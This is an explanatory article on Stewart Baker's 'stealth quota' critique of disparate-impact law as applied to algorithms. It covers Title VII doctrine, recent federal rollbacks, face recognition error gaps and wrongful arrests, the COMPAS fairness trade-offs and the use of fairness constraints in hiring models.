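# Stewart Baker on disparate impact law and algorithmic discrimination rules

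## Stewart Baker and the law of disparate impact

Stewart Baker (1947–2026), an American lawyer, argued that rules against "AI bias" push software developers to build hidden racial and gender quotas into the programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. He blamed the way the rules define bias. If any unequal result for a protected group counts as a harm, he reasoned, developers can remove the harm only by making the results equal, and they can do this inside the software, where nobody sees it.

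Baker called such a hidden demographic target a "stealth quota". The legal half of the argument concerns disparate impact, a doctrine of American civil rights law that is much older than the software. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, regardless of intent.

### Career and writings

Baker came to AI bias late, after a career in national security law that Bracy outlines in *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law, dies*. Baker clerked for Justice John Paul Stevens in 1977–78, worked at the Department of Education, and joined the law firm Steptoe & Johnson in 1981. From 1992 to 1994 he was general counsel of the National Security Agency, where he defended the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access. In 2005 he became the first assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security.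 By 2009 he was back at Steptoe, where he was a partner until 2024 according to Bracy, though a webinar notice from Legal Insurrection (2023) lists him as "Of Counsel". He started the Cyberlaw Podcast in 2013. He died while jogging on 30 April 2026, at 78.

His main writings and talks on AI bias make a short list:

- 2020: a panel with the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver and the lawyer Curt Levey, available as The Federalist Society's *Deep Dive Episode 114*.
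- 4 May 2021: a debate with Weaver, with Levey as moderator, in The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Bias*.
- 18 June 2021: Baker (2021), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, attacked a software industry report on AI bias as an attempt to impose quotas "by stealth".
- 2 February 2022: Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, put most of the disparities in face recognition down to technical causes.
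- October 2022: The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas*, Baker's main statement of the argument, on a blog written mostly by law professors. Baker (2022), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, took up the same theme with Weaver on 12 October.
- July 2023: the Legal Insurrection webinar, on the future of stealth quotas.
- 2024: three posts about a federal privacy bill, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions*, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress* and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*.

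### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, religion or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. A warehouse that refuses to hire women is an example. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to lift a 40-kilogram box, a rule that does not mention sex. If 160 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women pass, men pass at twice the rate of women. The rule may still be lawful, depending largely on whether the job involves lifting 40-kilogram boxes.

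Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, plainly covers the refusal to hire women. The Supreme Court read liability for disparate impact into it in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had openly discriminated against black workers until the Act outlawed the practice. It then used an intelligence test, in addition to a high school diploma requirement, to assign people to the better jobs. *Reassessing Disparate Impact*, by the Stanford law professor Banks, recounts that black workers did worse on the test because the segregated South had denied them good schools. Nobody had shown that the scores predicted performance at Duke Power. The Supreme Court struck down both requirements, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

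Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a case under the statute. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. In the warehouse, she must point to the lifting test, not just show that few women work there. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the staff lift such boxes all day, the employer will probably succeed. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt. In the warehouse, this might be a test with the trolley that the staff actually use.

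Convention partly determines how large a gap must be to count as disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. At the warehouse, 40% of women and 80% of men pass, a ratio of one half, so the test fails the rule. If 64% of women had passed, the test would have met the rule despite a gap of 16 percentage points. Courts do not use the four-fifths rule to define what is illegal, and they also ask whether chance could explain the difference.

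Courts usually compare the people selected with those who applied or were qualified to apply, not with the whole population. In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), the Supreme Court asked whether a test selects people in a racial pattern "significantly different" from that of the applicant pool. If 80 of the 100 women had passed the lifting test, women would have been a third of those who passed, well below their share of the population, but nobody would have had a claim against the test. Courts sometimes use population figures, mainly where a published requirement keeps people from applying. The Supreme Court did so in Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977), a case about minimum heights and weights for prison guards.

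In *Stealth Quotas*, Baker loosely defined "disparate impact" as any outcome in which benefits fail to reach a protected class "in proportion to its numbers in society". He was describing a bill, not Title VII, but the bill borrowed the term from Title VII, where it has a different meaning. The slip favours his conclusion, because a standard based on population would push employers toward quotas far more often than one based on qualified applicants.

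### The older worry about quotas

The fear that employers will hire by quota to avoid lawsuits is almost as old as Griggs, and Baker cited its history in the first of his 2024 posts on The Volokh Conspiracy. Justice Harry Blackmun, concurring in Albemarle, warned that employers might have little choice but a "subjective quota system". He thought that applying the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly would leave employers to choose between quotas and a ruinously expensive study to validate an employment test. The majority in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989) repeated the warning without mentioning the study, and Baker quoted that shortened version.

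Wards Cove is a mixed precedent for him. The plaintiffs had compared the mostly nonwhite workers on a salmon cannery's production line with the mostly white workers in its other jobs. The Court refused to allow liability on such raw figures, reasoning that it would leave many employers no practicable option except racial quotas. The Court's warning about quotas therefore describes the effects of a rule it rejected. Congress later overrode Wards Cove on a different point, returning the burden of proving business necessity to the employer, but it kept the requirement that plaintiffs tie the disparity to a specific practice. It added an exception for decision processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis, which could matter a good deal for machine learning.

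Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) is a better example for Baker because it shows the incentive acting on a real employer. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that almost all the high scorers were white and none was black, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. Justice Antonin Scalia, in a concurrence that Baker quoted, foresaw a "war between disparate impact and equal protection", the constitutional guarantee that government will treat people equally. But New Haven lost. The Court held that a city commits disparate treatment if it discards results because of race without a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. An employer that gives in to the pressure too readily therefore risks a disparate-treatment suit instead.

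Baker also relied on the law professor Gail Heriot, who argues that every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. For example, men are on average stronger than women, and Unitarians are more likely than Baptists to have degrees. Heriot promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could find a qualification that had made a difference in a real case and had no disparate impact on any race, colour, religion, sex or national origin group. She reported that she had not had to pay. With that many groups to compare, some difference will almost always turn up. However, *Trump’s Executive Order*, by the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, points out that a plaintiff has to show a "significant" or "substantial" disparity just to get past the first step of a lawsuit.

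Heriot's claim does establish that the business necessity defence matters a great deal, because if most qualifications can be challenged, employers are safe only if that defence works. Baker thought that it mostly does not, and wrote in 2024 that few if any hiring qualifications with a disparate impact "clearly pass muster". The Leadership Conference maintains that companies acting in good faith typically have no trouble with this step. Neither offers a count of cases. Baker's remarks in a 2021 debate at The Federalist Society are hard to reconcile with his 2024 post. He said in the debate that it is harder to call an AI hiring tool unrelated to the job, since the tool learns from people who have succeeded in it. If so, the defence should protect well-made hiring software better than it protects the average aptitude test.

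Title VII also addresses quotas directly. Section 703(j), part of the original Act, provides that nothing in the title requires an employer to give preferential treatment to any group because of an imbalance between its workforce and the population or the available labour force. The section says only that the law does not *require* preferences, so the Leadership Conference goes too far in describing it as an explicit ban on quotas. In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979), the Supreme Court relied on that wording to let a company run a voluntary training scheme that reserved half its places for black workers. Congress added a stricter provision, section 703(l), in 1991. It forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who met the four-fifths rule by adding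 points to women's scores would break it.

These provisions make open quotas legally dangerous in hiring, but they do not remove the incentive, since an employer can still drop a test or choose another with its results in mind. Nor do the provisions cover lending, housing or university admissions. Banks, who defends the doctrine, concedes that some of its proponents treat it as grounds for rejecting any practice with uneven results. He argues that it can also support selection on merit, because the threat of a suit gives employers a reason to drop criteria with no predictive value.

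### The federal retreat

Since 2025 the executive branch has largely taken the critics' side. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and begin repealing related regulations, and directed the attorney general to look for ways to challenge state laws. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination by recipients of federal money, with immediate effect and without public comment. The Education Department dropped its own standard for schools in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The following month, Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) reported a cutback at the Federal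 Trade Commission.

The most ambitious step came on 9 June 2026, about six weeks after Baker's death, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its employment guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers into decisions based on race. This was Baker's complaint about algorithms, applied to hiring in general. The Office reinterpreted Title VII's disparate-impact provisions as a means of catching probable intentional discrimination, rather than declaring them void. It drew on Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court had read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Under this reading, an employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose.

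The Office lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, which is hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the Court struck down much the same requirements in 1971. The presumption is also in tension with the 1991 Act, which makes the employer prove job-relatedness. Both sides rely on Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities (2015), where the Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability without safeguards could lead to quotas. The Office interprets the safeguards as constitutional limits that the EEOC has exceeded. The Leadership Conference interprets the result as a rejection of the constitutional attack, and cites a May 2025 review by two lawyers who knew of no court that had ever held the doctrine unconstitutional.

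The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and allowed other agencies to keep applying the guidelines. The federal government's personnel office had already removed them from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has also voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

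How much of this lasts depends on where each rule came from. Under Title VI, disparate impact existed only in regulations, so the claim ends when an agency repeals its regulation. Private plaintiffs have had no right to sue under those regulations since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001). In employment, the doctrine is in the statute, Title VII. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the June opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims. Housing claims rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act, which no agency can repeal.

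Employers therefore still face private plaintiffs who use disparate impact, even though the federal enforcer has abandoned it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking hiring tools for disparate impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that asking whether a screening device measures what the job requires is as suitable for a machine that scores résumés as it was for Duke Power's test. Bains, in *When Machines Discriminate*, looks to the states and private plaintiffs to keep asking that question. California, Colorado, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Washington have their own disparate-impact laws.

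## Whether unequal results show that an algorithm is biased

Disparate-impact law concerns the effects of a practice, regardless of motive. Public arguments about AI often confuse effects with motives. When a researcher finds that a program makes more mistakes about one group, for example, headline writers call the program racist. Baker thought this confusion was where the debate went wrong. In a 2021 Federalist Society debate, he said that people "misanthropomorphize" AI. Because a machine-learning system usually cannot explain its output, people imagine that it has a personality and then assume the worst about its intentions.

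Baker's opponent, Nicholas Weaver, described how such a system can go wrong without anyone intending it. Developers train a program on photos of dogs and wolves. It sorts new photos well, but only because it relies on the trees and snow common in wolf photos, so it does poorly on sled dogs. Baker accepted that AI has "the wolf problem for sure", but complained that critics blame racism before they test more mundane explanations, such as too few examples of a group in the training data. The law review article *Robophobia* makes the related point that people worry a great deal about machines' bias against humans but hardly at all about humans' bias against machines.

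An algorithm's lack of motive is weaker evidence that it is unbiased than Baker's rhetoric suggests. The Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's intelligence test even though the test had no motives. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) argue in *The Technology of Outrage* that the premise "algorithms cannot be biased" soon leads to absurdity if one also assumes that algorithms can replace people. Baker did not go that far. He granted that errors may be more common for some groups, but disputed the conclusions drawn from this.

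### A defect to fix or manage

Baker's alternative was to treat a disparity as a fault in a product. In his 2022 article on face recognition, he compared the technology with medicine. Many drugs work somewhat better in men than in women, or the reverse, and doctors ignore a small difference or change the dose. Even when a drug helps men but causes birth defects if pregnant women take it, nobody calls it sexist, and regulators and doctors control the risk with prescriptions and warnings. Baker complained that researchers studying algorithmic bias rarely consider whether a difference in error rates harms anyone, or whether a simple procedure could prevent the harm. Meanwhile, he wrote, the accusation of racism had led at least five states to ban or restrict their agencies' use of face recognition and had driven large American companies out of the market.

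The comparison is a good one, but following it would mean requiring more of developers than Baker did. American law requires a drug company to test its product and label the risks before selling it. Face recognition developers face no comparable requirement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests the algorithms that developers choose to submit, but it does not certify them. A patient also takes a drug for her own benefit, usually on a doctor's advice, while a suspect has no say in whether the police run his face through a database. In the debate, Baker partly conceded the need for stricter rules, answering "that may well be" when Weaver said that regulators would have to make developers open their training data to inspection.

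### Face recognition

A one-to-one check compares a face with a single photo, as at a passport gate. A one-to-many search compares it with a whole database, as when detectives try to identify someone in a still from a shop camera. Either can produce a missed match, in which the software fails to link two photos of the same person, or a false match, in which it links photos of two different people. A missed match at the gate delays a traveller by a few minutes, while a false match in a police search can put an innocent person in jail.

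Baker argued that face recognition had improved rapidly. He cited a 2012 study in which the best commercial systems succeeded about 94.5% of the time with photos of men, white people or the middle-aged, but 89.5% of the time with women, 88.7% with black people and 91.7% with the young. By 2018 NIST had found error rates below 0.2% in good conditions, with most of the remaining errors caused by ageing and injury. At the border, the error rate for women fell from 1.7% in a 2017 pilot to 0.2% in 2019, lower than the rate for men. Customs and Border Protection also found that race had a "negligible" effect, using travellers' citizenship as a stand-in for race.

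These figures appear to measure missed matches, and later evidence supports Baker on that type of error. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, reports in the talk *Face Recognition* that a leading algorithm will find a person in a database essentially every time if the photos are decent and not too old. The remaining errors come from very poor photos, long-term ageing, childhood and injury. Baker blamed bad lighting for much of the old racial gap, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also lists under-exposure of dark skin as a cause of missed matches.

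False matches, by contrast, occur mainly because two people's faces are alike, according to NIST. They occur even in pristine photos, so better lighting will not prevent them. Some algorithms also give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, possibly because the training data held too few faces from that group. NIST reported in December 2019 that the gaps between groups were much larger for false matches than for missed ones, and that they existed across many, though not all, of the algorithms it tested. Explore AI Ethics (2019) reprints the summary. Baker's article, published more than two years later, left this finding out.

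The gaps can be large even in one-to-one checks. Grother reports that one algorithm wrongly matched photos of two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were from eastern Europe and about once in 1,550 when both were from West Africa. Baker wrote that false matches at a checkpoint discriminate against nobody, since they only help identity thieves. But they also hurt the person whose passport the thief is carrying, and with this algorithm a West African man would be about 15 times as exposed as an eastern European man to a thief of his own age and region.

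NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples of one-to-many searches in which the false match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. A group with more faces in the database has more chances of a false match, and NIST warns against applying the ratios to other databases. Group size cannot explain the 19-fold gap, because this database held only 10,675 West African women and 27,994 eastern European women. It accounts for only a small part of the 200-fold gap, since there were a little over three times as many East Asian women as eastern European women.

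In another example in NIST's document, the rate was never more than three times that of eastern European women. This supports Baker's view of the problem as a defect, since some developers have evidently come much closer to fixing it than others. NIST (2019) observed that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate, and *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, stressed that the differences in the most accurate ones were "undetectable". But a police department that buys the wrong algorithm still gets the defect. NIST prefers the term "demographic differential" to "bias" because it considers it more precise.

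### The officer's own check

One of Baker's two reasons not to fear wrongful arrests was that the software reports a match only when it assigns a high probability to it, often 95%. Police searches don't usually work that way. NIST explains that similarity scores are not probabilities, and that a search with no threshold suits police investigations after an event. Such a search returns the most similar faces in the database, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every face returned belongs to someone else, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in such cases at 100%. Some tools start with a threshold, but the operator can lower it when the search returns nothing.

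The problem grows with the size of the database. Weaver noted in the debate that a 1% error rate is tolerable when software compares two photos, but not when it compares one photo with 10 million, which would produce 100,000 wrong matches (he said 10,000). Baker replied that a detective would still rather look through 10,000 faces than a million. Both men agreed that an officer should confirm any match before making an arrest.

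Baker's other reason for calm was that machine matches can be checked. In the article he proposed "additional confirmation" and suggested that the officer's own judgment and eyesight might be enough. Independent evidence, such as an alibi or phone records, is a sound check, but a second look at the photos is not, because people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. In a study that Grother cites, White and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates produced by passport software. The participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the software daily did no better than students. The officer checking a match also has an unusually hard task, since the software has just picked the best lookalikes out of a database that may hold millions of people.

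Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail over crimes in Maryland. According to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026), the officers' claimed verification was worthless because she looked like the suspect. Line-ups, which Baker presented as a model, have the same weakness. The ACLU of Minnesota points out that when police put the software's candidate among five other photos, that person will probably look the most like the culprit, so the witness may pick their photo. It links this problem to three wrongful arrests in Detroit.

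Police do not always follow rules that require them to corroborate a facial recognition match. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people on a match without other evidence, usually without checking basic facts such as alibis. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Florida treated candidate results as probable cause. In Florence, Kentucky, department policy allegedly allowed matches only as leads, yet a detective had the wrong man arrested for check fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the man's suit proceed in November 2026, ruling that the Constitution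 forbids arrests that rest on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Baker wrote in 2022 that there had been "very few such cases". The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) counted 15 publicly known cases in the United States by June 2026. That is still a small number, but it includes only people who found out why they had been arrested. Most were black, though the fifteenth, Robert Dillon, is white, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The pattern could come from the algorithms, the make-up of mugshot databases or the way officers treat black suspects, and 15 cases are too few to tell these apart. Baker was right that procedure matters more than the algorithm here, but he was much too confident that the procedure would be easy.

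### Recidivism scores

Baker's other main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

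Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both races. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Baker sided with the company. He said it was a case of "heads, ProPublica wins; tails, Compass loses", since a critic who is free to choose the measure can always find bias.

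The arithmetic behind this is short. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags as risky, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags by mistake. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives:

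FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, with PPV and TPR both at 60%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
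| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The score identifies reoffenders equally well in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both. But people in group A who will never reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as such people in group B. Raising group B's rate to 40% would mean flagging another 160 people who will never reoffend.

By ProPublica's count, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in Broward County reoffended. The true positive rates also differed, at 72% and 52%, which widened the gap in false positive rates. With these figures, the formula reproduces ProPublica's false positive rates to within a percentage point.

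Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, used this formula to show that a score with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with many levels. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

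Baker was right that ProPublica's gap does not by itself show that COMPAS was racist, because any imperfect score that met Northpointe's standard would have failed at least one of ProPublica's. But the theorem does not make Northpointe's standard the correct one. A judge deciding whom to release may care most about how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate.

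### What the scores learn from

The theorem also takes the data as given, and Weaver objected to that. He said that policing has biases, so any data recording its results will contain them unless somebody takes great care. Records of "reoffending" cover only the people whom the police caught or charged.

Suppose that half of each invented group actually reoffends, but the police catch all the reoffenders in group A and only three in five of those in group B. The records would then show rates of 50% and 30%, and the table above would be unchanged. If the police miss reoffenders in group B regardless of their scores, the 180 flagged people they caught there imply that 300 flagged people reoffended, which is everyone flagged in that group. In group A, only 300 of the 500 flagged people reoffended. The score would therefore be far harsher on group A, even though it looks equally reliable for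 both groups.

Weaver did not estimate how large the effect is in real data, and Baker thought that critics should have to. He called it "a cop out" to say that there is "probably bias" in the human decisions behind the training data. It is fair to expect an estimate from somebody who alleges a particular bias, but less fair to defend the score by pointing to the lack of one. Court records alone cannot show which crimes the police missed, and the seller of a score is at least as well placed as its critics to look for other evidence.

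Weaver also objected that COMPAS was not very good. He recalled that it had treated a white defendant with a long record more leniently than a black defendant without one, although any imperfect score will produce some pairs like that. He argued more convincingly that a much simpler model using criminal history gives better results. Baker agreed and said "you don't need the AI at all" if the model also includes age.

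*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) largely confirms this. Its model used only age and the number of past convictions, and it was right about 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A rule this simple lets a defendant see why he got his score, which COMPAS did not, but the model's false positive rates were still about 46% for black defendants and 25% for white defendants, nearly the same gap as COMPAS's.

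## Whether liability for disparate impact leads to quotas in software

Baker thought that gaps like the one in COMPAS would turn rules against disparate impact into quotas. His argument depends on all five of its steps, some of which are weaker than others.

### 1. Accurate models reproduce real differences between groups

Writing on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2022, Baker imagined an Ivy League university that trains a model on ten years of applications and the grades admitted students later earned. He wrote that the model would be very accurate and would probably pick a disproportionately large number of Asian students. A disparity can therefore come from history and individual choices rather than a flaw in the software.

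Often, though, the software is flawed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* gives examples. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the tool learned to mark down women. A health care algorithm used past spending to estimate medical need, so it underestimated the needs of black patients because American health care had spent less on them. SafeRent, which scores rental applicants, failed to account properly for housing vouchers that pay about 73% of the rent, so it rated voucher holders, who are disproportionately black and Hispanic, as worse risks than they were. Correcting such mistakes can both make a model more accurate and shrink the gap.

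Baker's university has a milder version of the problem, because it knows the grades only of the students it admitted and cannot check the model's predictions about the other applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, note that lenders have the same difficulty, since they see repayments only from people who got a loan.

Baker would probably have accepted most of this. He wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2024 that developers should never adjust an algorithm by group if better accuracy would remove the apparent bias. His first premise therefore applies only to the gaps that remain after developers have corrected the data and the target. Some gaps will remain, because groups differ in things employers and lenders reasonably care about, such as work experience.

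### 2. Developers cannot separate legitimate from illegitimate factors

Baker changed his mind about whether people can work out how an AI model reaches its results. In the 2021 debate at The Federalist Society, he suggested that varying a model's inputs and watching its outputs could reveal the significant factors and their rough weights. Weaver was more pessimistic and called getting AI to show its work an open research problem. By 2022 Baker agreed with Weaver, writing that experts "can't unpack the algorithm". The quota argument depends on this later view.

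His earlier view is closer to what lenders do. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American finance. Many institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, where green means a clear link to creditworthiness and red means banned. To reduce a disparity, they usually use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one variable, retrain the model, and check how the disparity and the accuracy change.

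Researchers can also reduce bias by changing a language model's internal processing. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested leading models on hiring decisions. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, and instructions to avoid bias did not solve the problem. The researchers then neutralised the patterns of internal activity that track race and gender, which usually cut the gap to under 1% with little loss of performance.

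These methods can show that a model responds to race, but they cannot determine whether a variable that merely correlates with race belongs in the model. Weaver warned that a model without access to race will quickly find proxies if it has people's names and postcodes. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds that rules against using race as an input may shield discrimination by proxy. But a postcode may also help predict whether someone will repay a loan. Baker replied to Weaver that many legitimate variables correlate with race or sex, and that banning all of them would amount to imposing quotas.

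Baker had a point, but it concerns law more than machine learning. A lender can use drop-one analysis to measure how much accuracy its model would lose without the postcode. A person must still decide whether using the postcode is fair, just as a court must decide whether a warehouse needs its lifting test.

### 3. So they can remove a disparity only by constraining results by group

Baker described three techniques. A developer can train the model on synthetic data, such as invented records of a world where men and women earn the same. A developer can also adjust the outputs afterwards, for example by raising one group's scores. The third technique is a penalty in training, which makes the model minimise something like this:

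prediction error + λ × (average score of group A − average score of group B)²

The developer chooses λ, and a higher value means a smaller gap but usually less accuracy. Conditions of this kind are called fairness constraints. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker compared them to training a company's promotion model to mark down engineers who are bad at softball. The company would get the best managers consistent with winning the office tournament, and it could use the same method to meet a racial target.

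Research largely supports Baker on penalties. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulated data for an employer that had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. They then trained a model to hire both sexes at similar rates without giving it data on anyone's sex. The model used hair length instead, so it rejected some short-haired women it would otherwise have hired and hired some long-haired men it would otherwise have rejected.

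Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues found much the same in networks that classify photos of faces (*Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022). The more heavily they penalised unequal results, the more accurately they could read a person's race or gender from the network's internal state. The researchers also identified people whom the network would have accepted if those people had appeared to belong to the other group. They concluded that such methods are probably unlawful disparate treatment in many American settings.

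The weak part of the premise is the word "only". Suppose an employer has 40 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its model picks 28 people from group A and 12 from group B, a ratio of 0.43. To meet the four-fifths rule it would have to pick 22 and 18, a ratio of 0.82, since 23 and 17 would give only 0.74. Group A would lose six places. The employer has at least three possible responses:

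| Response | Places for A and B | Role of group | Quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap six people by group | 22 and 18 | Decides who gets the six places | Yes |
| Prove the test job-related | 28 and 12 | None | No |
| Use an equally accurate model that ignores group | 22 and 18 | At most, helps the developer choose between models | No, unless the developer insists on the numbers |

To swap by group, the employer drops the six lowest-ranked people it picked from group A and takes the next six from group B. If each person dropped had a 65% chance of doing the job well and each replacement has a 50% chance, the employer can expect about one fewer good hire. Lipton and colleagues proved that, given good estimates of everyone's chances, separate cut-offs for each group are the most accurate way to meet a ratio such as four-fifths. An employer that must meet the ratio therefore has a practical reason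 to do what Baker feared, although section 703(l) forbids it for employment tests.

If the employer instead proves that the scores predict performance, nobody loses a place. A plaintiff could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and the other model could be that alternative.

The same data usually support many models that are equally accurate overall but pick different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Perhaps 30 of the 40 people the first model picks would do the job well. A second model that gives more weight to a work sample and less to unbroken employment might pick 22 people from Group A and 18 from Group B, and also find 30 good workers. Group A still loses six places, but the same scoring rule applies to everyone, and the split may change next year.

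Choosing among models by their racial results is not a quota in the ordinary sense, but it comes close if the developer keeps discarding models until one meets a racial target. In 2021 Baker described training that rejects any result not within "10 or 20 points" of proportional, and the amendment he drafted in 2024 would probably have banned this kind of selection too. A fair test of whether the target works as a quota is whether the developer would accept a worse model to meet it.

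### How often a better model exists

The Leadership Conference argues that developers can often replace a discriminatory model with an equally accurate and fairer one. This is mathematically possible. If 50 people in group A and 30 in group B would do the job well, someone who knew which ones could fill all 22 places for group A and all 18 for group B with good workers. Laufer and colleagues proved more generally that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only when a model is already extremely accurate. But their proof relies on knowing the outcomes in advance, which no employer can do, and they caution that an alternative that exists in theory may be hard to find or impossible to build.

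To test a simple search, they retrained models that predict who earns over $50,000 a year, chose the least unequal of up to 100 versions, and checked it on fresh data. The gap in selection rates shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Performance improved slightly in the most accurate type. On a smaller set of German credit records, they found no reliable reduction in the gap.

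The employer in the example needs to shrink a 16-point gap to 4 points, so a search like this would probably fall well short. Better methods may do more, but an equally accurate model with results of 22 and 18 may not exist. If it doesn't, and the employer has proved its test job-related, the employer wins the case and keeps its results of 28 and 12. Baker could reply that employers cannot count on proving job-relatedness, so the swap would be safer.

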